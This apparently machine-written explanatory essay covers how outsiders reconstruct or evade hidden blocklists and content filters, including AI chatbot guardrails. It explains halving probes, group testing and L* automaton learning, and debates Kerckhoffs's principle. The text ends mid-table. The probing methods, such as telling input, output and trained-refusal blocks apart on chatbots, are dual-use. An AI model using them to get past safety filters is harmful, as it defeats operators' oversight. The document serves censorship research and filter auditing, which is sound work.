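# Reconstructing hidden blocklists and filter rules: how it is done and what secrecy is worth

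## What hidden filters are and what can be learned about them

A filter is any automatic check that blocks, drops or flags text before or after a service handles it. Chat apps, search engines, email providers, online shops and AI assistants all use filters. Some filters consist of rules, fixed conditions that always give the same result for the same text. The simplest is a blocklist, a list of keywords that trigger the filter. Others are learned classifiers, which are models trained on examples. They score a text and block it if the score is above a threshold. An AI assistant often has one more layer, the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before the user writes anything.

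Operators often keep the details of their filters secret, mainly because they expect people to write around any rule they can read. Security engineers have long distrusted this reasoning, and usually cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century and holds that a system's security should rest on its key and not on a hidden design. The value of secrecy depends on how much outsiders can find out anyway and how much effort it takes, and they can find out a good deal. *Engrave Danger* (2021), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, identified 1,105 keyword rules behind Apple's product engraving service in six regions.

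### One message, stage by stage

Imagine a hobby forum with an AI assistant that replies to posts. The operator wants no gambling promotion. Someone posts "Win big at our CAS1NO tonight".

The first stage is normalisation, which standardises spelling and symbols. Software puts the post into lower case, strips stray spaces and turns the digit back into a letter, so that "CAS1NO" becomes "casino" and a single list entry covers many spellings. Users never see this step, and operators vary in how much of it they do. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) examined a keyword block that Google applied to advertisers' searches for videos to advertise on. Of 17 multiword phrases that Google blocked, ten returned full results once the reporters removed the spaces.

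The cleaned post then goes to the keyword rules. An operator can hide both the entries and the matching logic, which matters nearly as much. An exact-match rule for "bet" misses "bets", while a partial-match rule catches "alphabet". A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and it can do either kind of matching. Commercial filters openly offer a choice of matching method. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* has the operator mark each entry as exact match or regex. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a filter that Amazon's cloud division rents to companies building AI applications, describes exact-match word lists and, separately, custom regexes.

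The Markup inferred that Google was using both kinds of match. Google blocked any search containing "sex", even within a longer word, which would include "Essex". It also blocked terms containing "terrorist" but allowed the plural. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists imperfect regexes among the causes of overblocking, the blocking of material that the operator never meant to block. A rule can also be a keyword combination, which blocks a message only when it contains all of the listed words. The forum might allow "casino" and "bonus" separately but block any post with both.

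A learned classifier may catch the post even if it contains no listed word, because "win big" and "tonight" resemble the advertisements in its training data. At this stage, an operator can hide the set of categories and the threshold. As of 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and four severity levels, with a default that blocked anything rated medium or high. AWS names six categories and lets each customer set the strength of each one. The vendors therefore publish the available categories and settings, but a user of the finished product still does not know which ones the operator chose.

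If the post isn't blocked, the language model receives it along with the system prompt, which might contain an instruction never to discuss gambling sites. The operator can keep that wording secret. The model may also refuse because its developer trained it to, with no filter or instruction involved. These cases look much the same to the user. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with the chatbot DeepSeek, which showed no warning when it blocked a question on arrival. The researchers had to read the network traffic to tell such a block from a later one or from a trained refusal.

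The last check is on the model's reply. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the software replaces a reply that fails this check with a preset message or masks the sensitive parts. All five chatbots that Ablove and colleagues studied blocked both questions and answers, and three also blocked after a web search, before the answer began. Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival in all five test runs. Blocking of answers was much less consistent. Of 349 queries whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked every time. That makes sense, since the model writes a new answer on each run, so the check is applied to different text.

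The order of the stages can vary. Wendzel and colleagues note that censors often run quick, crude checks on everything and reserve more intensive analysis for whatever looks interesting. AWS evaluates all of a customer's input policies in parallel to save time. But its pricing gives operators a reason to block early, because the customer pays only for the check if a prompt is blocked, but for two checks and generating the reply if the reply is blocked.

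An operator can also hide that a filter exists. WeChat, the Chinese chat app, once showed users a notice about local laws when it blocked a message. By June 2016, according to Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), blocked messages did not arrive and no notice appeared, so users could discover the block only by comparing chat logs. Similarly, Google's advertising portal showed advertisers the same empty page whether a term was blocked or had no matching videos. The Markup could tell the two apart only by reading the data that passed between the portal and Google's server, where the two responses had different formats. After the reporters presented their findings, Google blocked more terms, but the data for these new blocks matched the response to gibberish, which made them harder for outsiders to verify.

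### Reconstruction and evasion

Reconstruction means building a full or partial copy of a hidden rule set. It is easily confused with evasion, which means getting one forbidden text past the filter.

Suppose a forum's blocklist has five words: casino, jackpot, lottery, poker, and roulette. A spammer who has never seen the list posts "Win big at our casino tonight" and gets an error. The spammer changes "casino" to "club" and the post appears. After two messages, the spammer has good reason to suspect that "casino" is blocked, but doesn't know what the other entries are or how many there are.

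Reconstruction takes far more work. Someone who tries a dictionary of 50,000 words, one per message, needs 50,000 probes (messages sent to a filter to learn from its response). Testing words in batches cuts the number sharply, but testing from a dictionary would still miss any listed brand name that the dictionary lacks.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) defines the difference mathematically, building on earlier work by Lowd and Meek. A cost function *A*(*x*) measures how far a text *x* is from the text the evader would most like to send. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of *A*(*x*) among all the texts that the filter passes. An evader does nearly as well as possible by finding a passing text whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times that minimum, for some small ε.

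In the forum example, suppose the spammer wants to replace as few words as possible. The original post fails, so the spammer must replace at least one word. The version with "club" passes with only one replacement, so the spammer has found an optimal solution with four-fifths of the list still unknown.

The theorem covers filters in which either the passed texts or the blocked texts form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The five-word list qualifies because, when each text is described by its word counts, the passed texts have a count of zero for all five words, and so does every point between two of them. Nelson and colleagues proved that for these filters, near-optimal evasion, measured by the weighted sum of the changes to each feature, takes a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Reconstructing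 the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries.

The proof assumes that the evader has unlimited queries and knows exactly which features the filter uses, and that the filter does not change during the search. These assumptions favour the evader, so the proof describes a worst case for the operator and does not show how much effort a real spammer would need on a live service. The gap between the two goals also narrows for a spammer who must send thousands of different texts, since each new text may hit a different entry.

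If the forum published its toy list, the spammer would write "club" straight away and send one message. With the list hidden, the spammer sends two. The extra effort due to secrecy, meaning what evasion takes beyond what it would take if the rules were public, is therefore one message. If the forum drops posts silently, the extra effort also includes a second account, which the spammer needs to check whether the posts arrived.

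### Three routes, and what they cost

Outsiders can learn hidden rules by asking the filter, by opening the software or by obtaining documents.

Researchers usually query a filter by sample testing, which means sending many candidate texts and recording which ones are blocked. Citizen Lab had to study WeChat this way because its filtering runs on the operator's servers. In June 2016, its researchers sent 26,821 keywords through one-to-one chat and found two blocked, the simplified and traditional spellings of "Falun Gong", the name of a spiritual movement banned in China. They repeated the test in August and found none blocked. Such a test doesn't show whether words outside the sample are blocked, and its results can go out of date within weeks.

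Opening the software works when the filtering is client-side, meaning it runs on the user's own device. The app then often contains its blocklist, and a researcher who takes the app apart gets the full list for that version, including entries nobody would have thought to try. Citizen Lab names TOM-Skype, the version of Skype for the Chinese market, and the chat app LINE as cases where this worked. The team had also extracted those 26,821 keywords from other Chinese apps this way, then reused them as its sample for WeChat.

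Documents range from published manuals to court exhibits and leaked files. They can contain information that probing can't reveal, such as the reason for a rule or the date someone added it, but they can also be out of date or incomplete. The Microsoft and Amazon manuals are the least sensitive example, since they describe categories and defaults but don't include any customer's list.

Testing a hidden filter takes probes and often accounts, and the number of probes depends heavily on the method. In *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, Xiong and Knockel (2019) found the responsible combination with, on average, 10.3% as many messages as the earlier procedure needed. They wanted to send fewer messages because new registration restrictions had made accounts scarce and WeChat testing steadily less economical. Ablove and colleagues also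 had difficulty getting accounts, since Chinese chatbots commonly require a text-message code to open one, and some accept only mainland phone numbers, which are tied to identity cards. One service, Kimi, limited free queries so tightly that the team opened a new browser session for each question.

The same team used automated software to run 240 queries five times on each of five services, and the 6,000 chats took eight days. The prober has to pay for phone numbers and subscriptions. Probing also costs the operator money, at least when the operator rents its filter, because AWS charges its customer for evaluating a prompt even if the prompt is blocked.

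The risk of detection is the hardest drawback of probing to quantify, and for some people it outweighs the others. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) recounts earlier research on the Chinese video platform YY, which found that when a message contained a keyword from certain lists, the app sent the message to the company's server, along with the user IDs of the sender and receiver. Probing such a filter therefore also informs its operator. Nelson and colleagues observe that their algorithms are not covert, because queries that start from the text the evader wants to send reveal the evader's intention.

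### Who does this, and why

Evaders want to get one text past a filter and have little use for a complete list of what it blocks. Many are not technical. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes ordinary users of the gaming platform who tried variants of blocked terms to learn what the chat filter would allow, some to move a conversation to another app or share a location. The paper treats the practice as a privacy risk and a serious challenge to the filter's robustness.

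Censorship researchers want the list itself, and its changes over time, because the entries are evidence of what a government or company wants to suppress. Journalists need less. The Markup kept its test list to 86 well-known hate terms, so that nobody could turn the story into an argument about the choice of terms, and found that Google blocked 28 and left 58 open to advertisers. Auditors need to know how often a filter blocks harmless text and how often it misses its target. Operators sometimes have to audit their own filters in the same way. AWS updates the models behind its filter automatically and advises customers to keep testing, so even the company running the filter cannot know its exact behaviour from the settings page. Competitors have commercial motives. The AWS manual, for example, suggests competitors' names as words that a customer might want to block.

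The evidence on these questions is of several kinds, each with limits. Argument can identify which drawbacks matter but cannot measure them. A mathematical proof gives firm bounds for an idealised filter, which may not resemble a real one. Measurements of live services record what a filter did to particular texts, from particular accounts, on particular days. Case reports establish that something happened, but seldom how often. Documents give the wording of a rule without proving that the operator enforced it. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating how much inside knowledge helps an evader, though usually on a filter and a task that the researchers chose. Legal texts specify what operators must disclose but do not show whether they comply.

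## Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secret rules

The usual argument against relying on secret rules began as advice to the French army. In the early 1880s the army wrote its secret telegrams with a code dictionary, a book that assigns a group of numbers or letters to each word or phrase. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought this was a bad system, mainly because it was secure only if the enemy never got the book.

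Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share for an unlimited time. The second, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. He was referring to the secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and devices that make up the system, not of the key, which is the short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change.

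Later versions of Kerckhoffs's principle are shorter. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, defines it as the rule that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's version, "the enemy knows the system". In 2009 the American researcher Steven Bellovin told designers to assume that their opponents know the system in detail. A former US security official had told him that the National Security Agency's computer security centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

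All of these versions concern what a designer should assume, and none requires publication. An operator can therefore hide a blocklist and still respect the principle, as long as the filter would work tolerably well after a leak. The slogan "no security through obscurity" is blunter and easier to misread. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, one of the people who popularised the slogan in the early 1990s accepts some blame for its spread.

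Saltzer and Schroeder went further in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles, "open design", states that the design should not be secret and that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Levchenko (2017) still taught this principle in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

### Why engineers distrust a secret design

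Secrets leak when many people hold them. Kerckhoffs thought that if too many officers carried the secret, the army could lose it in any engagement that one of them fought in, even if no clerk was corrupt. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Client-side filtering is the clearest example, since every user who installs the app gets a copy of the list. A list on the operator's own server has far fewer holders, though they still include engineers, moderators and perhaps contractors.

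Secret designs also miss out on review. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Their draft expired without becoming an internet standard, so it has no authority beyond its reasoning. They based their argument on the history of cryptography, in which they said open analysis had repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers had missed.

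Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes the special processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. These had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had ever looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Anderson uses the case to show how brittle an unexamined design can be. It can also be used to argue for secrecy, because the obscure design seems to have served the banks for a long time before anybody published an attack on it.

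A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design. The correspondents can choose a new key, but the owner of a design that depended on secrecy has to invent another, distribute it and train people to use it. Petitcolas argues more generally that every secret is a place where a security system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

### Is a blocklist a key?

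An operator could accept all of this and still hide the blocklist. Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, and the operator can say the list is the key. The Microsoft and Amazon manuals fit this argument quite well, since they describe the matching methods openly and each customer supplies its own words. The comparison depends on whether a blocklist has the properties that make a key worth hiding. A key is hard to guess, using it does not reveal it, and it is easy to replace.

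Blocklist entries are easier to guess than cryptographic keys, because people generate keys at random but choose entries for what they mean. An operator who wants to keep gambling promotion off a forum lists the words that gambling promoters use, and the promoters already know those words. The Markup's reporters guessed right with about a third of the hate terms they tried on Google, though Citizen Lab's much larger sample turned up almost nothing in WeChat's one-to-one chat. Both teams were trying to learn what was on a list, whereas a spammer whose post has just been blocked only has to guess among the words in that post.

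A key should also stay secret when it is used. With a sound cipher, an eavesdropper can collect thousands of encrypted messages without getting any closer to finding the key. A blocklist works by stopping messages, and a sender who can see that a message was stopped learns something about the list.

The size of a list can hide how serious this is. Here is an illustration, with sizes borrowed from a real probing study. Suppose an outsider has 505,902 candidate words and knows that exactly 1,045 of them are on the blocklist. The number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose 1,045 items from 505,902. Its logarithm to base 2 gives the outsider's uncertainty in bits:

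log₂ C(505,902, 1,045) ≈ 10,800 bits

The outsider can reconstruct the whole blocklist with 505,902 yes-or-no tests, because they can test each word separately. At one test a second, that takes just under six days, even though the blocklist carries far more uncertainty than the 128 bits in a 128-bit key.

Nobody can test a 128-bit key piece by piece. A wrong guess rules out only itself, because a guess with 127 correct bits fails in the same way as a guess with none. The key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying half of them at a billion guesses a second would take about 5 × 10²¹ years. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits shows how much easier guessing becomes when each piece can be tested separately. The lock has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are enough.

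The calculation favors the outsider because it assumes that each entry is a single word, that every entry is among the candidates, and that the operator lets somebody send half a million test messages without closing the account or changing the list. Testing words one at a time also misses keyword combinations, since each word passes by itself, and 505,902 words form about 128 billion possible pairs. A tester can check many pairs at once by putting many words in one message, but combinations are still the part of a blocklist that most resembles a key.

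A blocklist is least like a key in how hard it is to replace. A new key protects as well as the old one did, but if somebody publishes the forum's blocklist, the operator can't replace "casino" with some other word, because "casino" is what the operator wants to block. The operator can add variant spellings, but the published entries have to stay. The exception is a short-lived entry, such as a phrase from one spam campaign, which the operator would have dropped anyway once the campaign ended.

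Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys at will essential, but he also called it a deceptive advantage that no army should count on through a long campaign. Most blocklists are less like those keys than like the dictionary he condemned, because they are long lists of words, in constant use, that their owners cannot quickly change. So an operator should not depend on the list staying secret, but the case for hiding it anyway is better than the slogan suggests.

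### Pits and cameras

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy official in the Clinton administration, started from the fact that armies do hide their defences. The standard example in Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, is a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but if that person survives or has companions, the next trespasser knows to walk around it.

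The value of hiding the pit depends on how often attackers come, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they pass it on. Swire combines these into a single measure, how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Against a computer firewall, the barrier between a private network and the internet, attackers can send thousands of probes with little effort from anywhere in the world and share the results within the hour. Secrecy therefore helps much less than it does on a battlefield. The same is usually true for the filter on a public chat service.

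Repeated attempts usually expose a hidden defence, but not always, because some defences give no sign that they have been triggered. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. An error message is like the pit because it reveals the block to the sender. A filter that delivers the message normally and quietly flags the account for human review is more like the camera, and its rules can stay hidden much longer. WeChat's silent blocking falls between the two, since users can still uncover it with some effort. Swire notes that intruders can work out where the camera stood if the defender publishes the pictures, and spammers could similarly learn about a filter's rules from a wave of account closures.

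A defender can also try to keep changing the defences so that attackers can't use what they learned from earlier attempts. For a filter, this might mean changing the rules at unpredictable times or giving different users slightly different ones. Swire acknowledges that shifting defences also burden legitimate users, and mentions having to change a government password every 90 days. On a chat service, users might find that a harmless message goes through on Monday but is blocked on Tuesday.

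Swire's 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, puts the choice in a grid, with how much disclosure helps attackers on one side and how much it helps defenders on the other. The last column below adds examples from filtering.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Text-matching software that many operators share |
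| Military | High | Low | Phrases from a spam campaign that only one forum faces |
| Information sharing | High | High | The same phrases, when other forums face the same campaign |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Common swear words |

The grid is useful because it stops people treating a blocklist as one thing. An operator might sensibly publish its swear words and hide this week's spam phrases. The grid's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the values. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objected that the amount attackers learn from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed in the comments that the estimate is often hard.

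Swire had compared attackers' knowledge to a stock market, where beating the market takes the best available information. In the same exchange, Swire restated the blog's objection that a hacker needs only enough information to get started and can work out the rest by trying, and conceded that to the extent that this was right, there was less reason for secrecy. The objection matters more for filters, because evading a filter takes less knowledge than reconstructing its list. The spammer who changed "casino" to "club" knew almost nothing about the list, so a defender who measures secrecy by how little of the list outsiders know will overrate it.

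### When open and closed come out equal

Anderson's argument is more mathematical, and it seems at first to make the dispute pointless. He first presented it in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starting from models of how testing improves software. The argument assumes that testers look for bugs at random, and that bug *i* has a probability of e^(−Eᵢt) of remaining undetected after *t* tests. In a large system, after long testing, the probability that the next test causes a security failure is then roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was initially.

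Now hide the source code, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But the testers who find bugs so that the vendor can fix them slow down by the same factor, so their *t* tests do the work of only *t*/λ. The two effects cancel:

*K* / (λ × *t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

With *K* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, an open system fails about once in 10,000 hours of attack. If the code is hidden and λ is 5, the same testing is worth only 2,000 hours, but each hour of attack is worth only a fifth as much. The failure rate is therefore 1/(5 × 2,000), the same as before.

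According to Anderson, the theorem requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent and identically distributed, that testers discover them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. He does not claim that real systems meet these conditions, but the theorem shows where to look for reasons why openness or secrecy might be better in a particular case.

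Filters break nearly every condition, including the assumption that secrecy slows both sides. A forum's staff can read their own blocklist, so hiding it slows only outsiders, which favours secrecy. Anderson's answer for ordinary software is that outside testers are so numerous that their work soon far exceeds the insiders', even if λ is as high as 100. But those testers report what they find, while a spammer who discovers that "club" gets through has every reason to keep quiet, so outside effort does much less to improve the filter.

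The assumption that flaws can be repaired promptly also fails for filters. A programmer can usually fix a bug without taking away something users want, but the forum's operator can't block "club" without blocking the chess club. And the gaps in a filter are related, so one trick can exploit many of them. Removing the spaces got most of The Markup's blocked phrases past Google. Google could have closed those gaps with one change, but until it did, anyone who knew the trick could use all of them.

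Another of Anderson's calculations fits filters better than the theorem does. In it, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and is very unlikely to have found the one the attacker uses. Ordinary language has an enormous number of ways to say the same thing, so someone evading a filter has the same advantage as the attacker, whether or not the list is public.

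The equivalence does not carry over to filters. Whether publishing the rules helps or harms a filter depends largely on who would read them. A hobby forum that published its gambling list would gain few reviewers and help a few spammers. A company that filters messages for hundreds of millions of people would attract researchers, journalists and annoyed users, who could point out gaps and wrongful blocks. Their reports would improve the filter only if the company acted on them.

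### Secrecy as an extra layer

Many engineers who accept Kerckhoffs's principle still hide their designs. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged this view in a footnote and associated it especially with people used to military security. They described it as accepting that a mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance, but holding that secrecy may still make it harder to break in, and especially to do so undetected. Security people call this defence in depth, which means using several layers so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next, as on Swire's path with more than one pit.

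For filters, the stronger argument for secrecy is that it helps the operator detect attempts to evade the rules. If the forum's rules were public, a spammer could run them on a home computer, adjust the text until it passed, and post it without the operator seeing any earlier attempts. When the rules are hidden, the spammer has to submit drafts that fail to the forum itself, and each failure leaves a record tied to an account.

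Secrecy also stops some people altogether, a real benefit that the slogan leaves out. Swire interviewed network security experts and concluded that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that somebody else wrote, and if a step fails they don't know why. There must be plenty of spammers like that, who paste in an advert, see it fail and go elsewhere. Swire didn't count such attackers, though, and he called for systematic research on the question.

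How much the risk of detection helps depends on what the outsider is trying to do. Someone who sends 505,902 single-word messages to reconstruct the list is easy to notice, but one who resends a rejected post with one word changed looks like a person correcting a typo. The risk of detection therefore does much less to protect the forum, which is what the operator cares about, than to protect the list.

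Secrecy usually has drawbacks even as an extra layer. The operator gives up outside review, and people whose harmless messages disappear can't find out why. An operator who trusts the secret may also put off repairs, which is what worried Bellovin and Bush. Operators can check for this by asking what would happen if the whole list appeared online tomorrow. If the filter would stop working, secrecy was the main defence, not an extra layer. If evaders would save a message or two, secrecy adds a little protection, but the operator would have to measure it to know how much.

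### Nothing strong to fall back on

A defender of secret rules can object to the comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers can publish their algorithms because the algorithms are strong and only the key has to stay secret. Nobody has a filter rule that separates gambling promotion from every other sentence about casinos. An operator who follows Kerckhoffs and publishes a weak rule with no key behind it gives up secrecy, which was the filter's only protection.

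Swire's model supports this. In it, hiding a flaw makes more sense when defenders have already fixed everything they can, because publicity then informs attackers without improving the defence. His example is cryptography itself. In the early twentieth century, before machine encryption, Europe's best codebreakers could read other countries' diplomatic dispatches fairly easily. Swire argues that hiding and deception would become more important in cryptography again if the mathematics behind modern encryption failed.

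Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that access should be based on permission, makes the filter's position look even weaker. Under this principle, a system refuses everything it doesn't explicitly allow. A mistake tends to shut out somebody who should get in, and that person complains. A system that lists what to exclude tends to fail by letting things through, and nobody may notice. A blocklist is this second kind of system, but a chat service can hardly avoid using one, since it can't list every acceptable sentence in advance.

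All of this is true and explains why operators want secrecy more than cryptographers do, but it doesn't make the rules any easier to keep secret. A weak filter's visible blocks reveal its rules just as a strong one's would, and a weak filter probably has more gaps to find. Kerckhoffs also allowed for imperfect mechanisms. He conceded that a mathematically unbreakable system was impossible without secrecy, and asked instead for one that was unbreakable in practice. Even that is too much to expect of a filter. The nearest equivalent is to make evasion difficult in ways that still work after the rules leak, for instance by limiting how many messages a new account can send or by having people review suspicious posts.

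The rest of the objection is mostly about time. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that wartime orders needed to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. Kerckhoffs rejected this, partly because many messages matter for longer than a day. The argument may suit filters better than it suited military orders, since a rule against one afternoon's spam only has to stay hidden for that afternoon. But Kerckhoffs also rejected it because an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Filters have much the same problem, since once a spammer finds a wording that passes and shares it, everyone else can use it until the operator changes the rule.

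## How many questions it takes to learn a rule

A rule against one afternoon's spam is worth hiding only if outsiders need longer than an afternoon to learn it. That time depends on how many probes they need and how fast they can send them. Computer scientists have worked out the number of probes for several kinds of filter. Most of their proofs assume that the filter answers every probe, always gives the same answer to the same text and never penalizes the sender, so the results describe what an outsider could do under ideal conditions.

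### Halving a blocked text

Suppose the forum rejects a post of 1,024 characters because it contains one listed word. A tester who deleted one character at a time could need about a thousand probes to find the word. The tester can instead start by sending only the first 512 characters. If they pass, the word ends in the second half of the post, and if they fail, it ends in the first half. Each probe of this kind halves the number of places where the word could end, so ten are enough to find where it ends, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

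Suppose the blocked word is "casino", at characters 701 to 706. The first 512 characters pass, the first 768 fail and the first 640 pass. The first 704 also pass, but the first 736, 720, 712, 708 and 706 all fail. The first 705 pass, so the word ends at character 706. Cutting from the front likewise finds the start in at most ten more probes. For a text of *n* characters, the total is about 2 log₂ *n*, so doubling the length of the post adds only two probes.

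Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) used this method to study search censorship on platforms in China. The method finds the exact ends of a censored word, which helps avoid mistakes about why a search is blocked. After Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had a heated public exchange with Xi Jinping in 2022, a journalist noticed that the social network Weibo was censoring searches for "potato". According to Citizen Lab, the trigger was "pot", slang for marijuana, although the censorship seemed to be about Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname is "little potato".

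Keyword combinations take longer, but not much longer. The shortest opening of the post that still fails now ends with whichever listed word comes last. The tester finds where that word starts, keeping the earlier text in the message because the other words are in it, and then sends the word alone. If it passes, the tester searches the earlier text for the next word, and continues until the words found so far are enough to trigger the filter. Each word costs about 2 log₂ *n* probes plus one check, so a combination of *k* words takes about

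*k* × (2 log₂ *n* + 1) probes.

For three words in a 1,024-character post, that is 63 questions. Xiong and Knockel's version took about 35 messages per news article on WeChat, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship.

A tester who guessed instead would have about 21 trillion sets of three words to choose from in a 50,000-word dictionary. Nearly all of the difference comes from starting with a text that the filter has already blocked, which limits the search to the words in that text. This method finds one rule at a time. If a post contains several blocked combinations, the code that Citizen Lab published as *censored keyword isolation* returns one of them, and the tester has to remove it and run the code again to find the rest.

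Halving also depends on the fact that adding text to a blocked message never gets it past a blocklist. This is often not true of learned classifiers, because harmless words can lower a message's score.

### Testing words in groups

A tester who has no blocked text can still use fewer probes by putting many candidate words in one message. If the message passes, all of the words are cleared. If it is blocked, the tester can find the blocked word by repeatedly halving the list and testing again. Mathematicians call this group testing: finding a few defective items in a large set by testing several together. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the mathematics, covers applications in biology, communications and data science.

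In the earlier illustration, 1,045 of 505,902 candidate words were listed, and the outsider's uncertainty came to about 10,800 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no method can guarantee finding the full list in fewer than about 10,800 probes. Hwang's method, based on repeated halving, needs at most about one more probe per listed word than this minimum, or roughly 11,850 in total. Testing each word separately would take about 43 times as many.

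The calculation assumes that messages can be any length, but real services limit it. Citizen Lab kept its Weibo queries to 40 bytes, about 20 Chinese characters, and its Bing queries to 150 bytes. If only ten candidates fit in a message, the tester needs more than 50,000 messages to test each candidate once, and most of the saving disappears. A length limit is therefore a fairly good defence against bulk testing, but it does not protect a word in a post that the forum has just rejected.

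### Rules written as patterns

Halving finds the words that triggered a rule, but not always the logic that connects them. Citizen Lab illustrates this with a rule made of "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif". If the rule only requires all three words to be present, it blocks both "gif of Xi Jinping" and "Xi Jinping gif". A regular expression that requires them in that order blocks only "Xi Jinping gif". Testing "Xi Jinpingif" also distinguishes the two rules, because the unordered rule lets "Jinping" and "gif" share the letter "g" and the regular expression does not.

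To learn a regular expression completely, an outsider has to learn the finite automaton behind it. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a text one character at a time and has a fixed number of states. The current state and the next character determine the next state, and the automaton blocks the text if it finishes in certain states. An automaton that blocks any text containing "bet" needs four states: one for no progress, one after "b", one after "be", and one after "bet", which it never leaves. Reading "alphabet" puts it in that last state, so it would block the word.

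In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied what a learner can find out from different kinds of question. A membership query, which for a filter is a probe, asks whether a particular text belongs to the hidden set. An equivalence query submits a whole model of the rule and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a text that the model and the real rule classify differently.

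Angluin showed that a learner using both kinds of query can reconstruct an entire list of keyword combinations, with the number of queries growing only polynomially in the number of words and combinations. Each counterexample is a blocked message that the learner's current list would not block. The learner removes the words that don't affect whether the message is blocked and adds the remaining combination to the list.

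Angluin's best-known algorithm, L*, published in 1987, does the same for automata. The learner can't see the states, so it identifies each one by a string that leads to it. Two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces one text that is blocked and one that passes.

Here is how this works for "bet":

1. The learner tries the empty text and every single letter. They all pass, so the first model has one state and blocks nothing.
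2. An equivalence query returns "bet" as a counterexample. The learner uses halving to find where the model goes wrong, which yields the ending "et". Adding "et" to "b" gives a blocked text, while "et" alone passes, so "b" leads to a new state.
3. The learner tries every letter after "b" and builds a two-state model, which still blocks nothing. The same counterexample comes back and now yields the ending "t". This separates "be" from the starting state.
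4. Trying every letter after "be" turns up the blocking state. The model now has four states, and a third equivalence query confirms it.

For an automaton with *s* states, an alphabet of *a* characters and counterexamples of at most *m* characters, an improved version of L* needs at most about *s*²(*a* + 1) + *s* log₂ *m* membership queries. With 26 letters, learning the "bet" rule could take up to 438 queries. A tester who started from the blocked word "alphabet" could isolate "bet" in six queries by repeated halving. L* needs many more queries because it makes a complete copy of the rule, which requires establishing what every character does in every state.

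### Fifteen web filters

*Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) measured how many questions it takes to learn real rules. The test set was 15 regular expressions from ModSecurity and PHPIDS, two web application firewalls, which are programs that screen requests to a website for attack code. As automata, the rules had between 7 and 179 states, over an alphabet of 92 characters.

L* needed 4,389 membership queries for the smallest filter and 2,417,741 for one with 164 states. The formula gives a maximum of about 2.5 million for the 164-state filter, so actual query counts can come close to the theoretical limit.

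The researchers then tried a symbolic automaton, which groups characters that have the same effect. At the start of a search for "bet", only "b" matters, so one instruction can cover the other 91 characters. The symbolic learner tests a few characters, provisionally puts the rest in the largest group, and adds exceptions when a counterexample shows they are needed. The table gives six of the 15 results. "Ratio" compares all queries of both kinds, and the last column gives the share of states that the symbolic learner recovered without true equivalence queries.

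| States | L*: membership | L*: equivalence | Symbolic: membership | Symbolic: equivalence | Ratio | Recovered without equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
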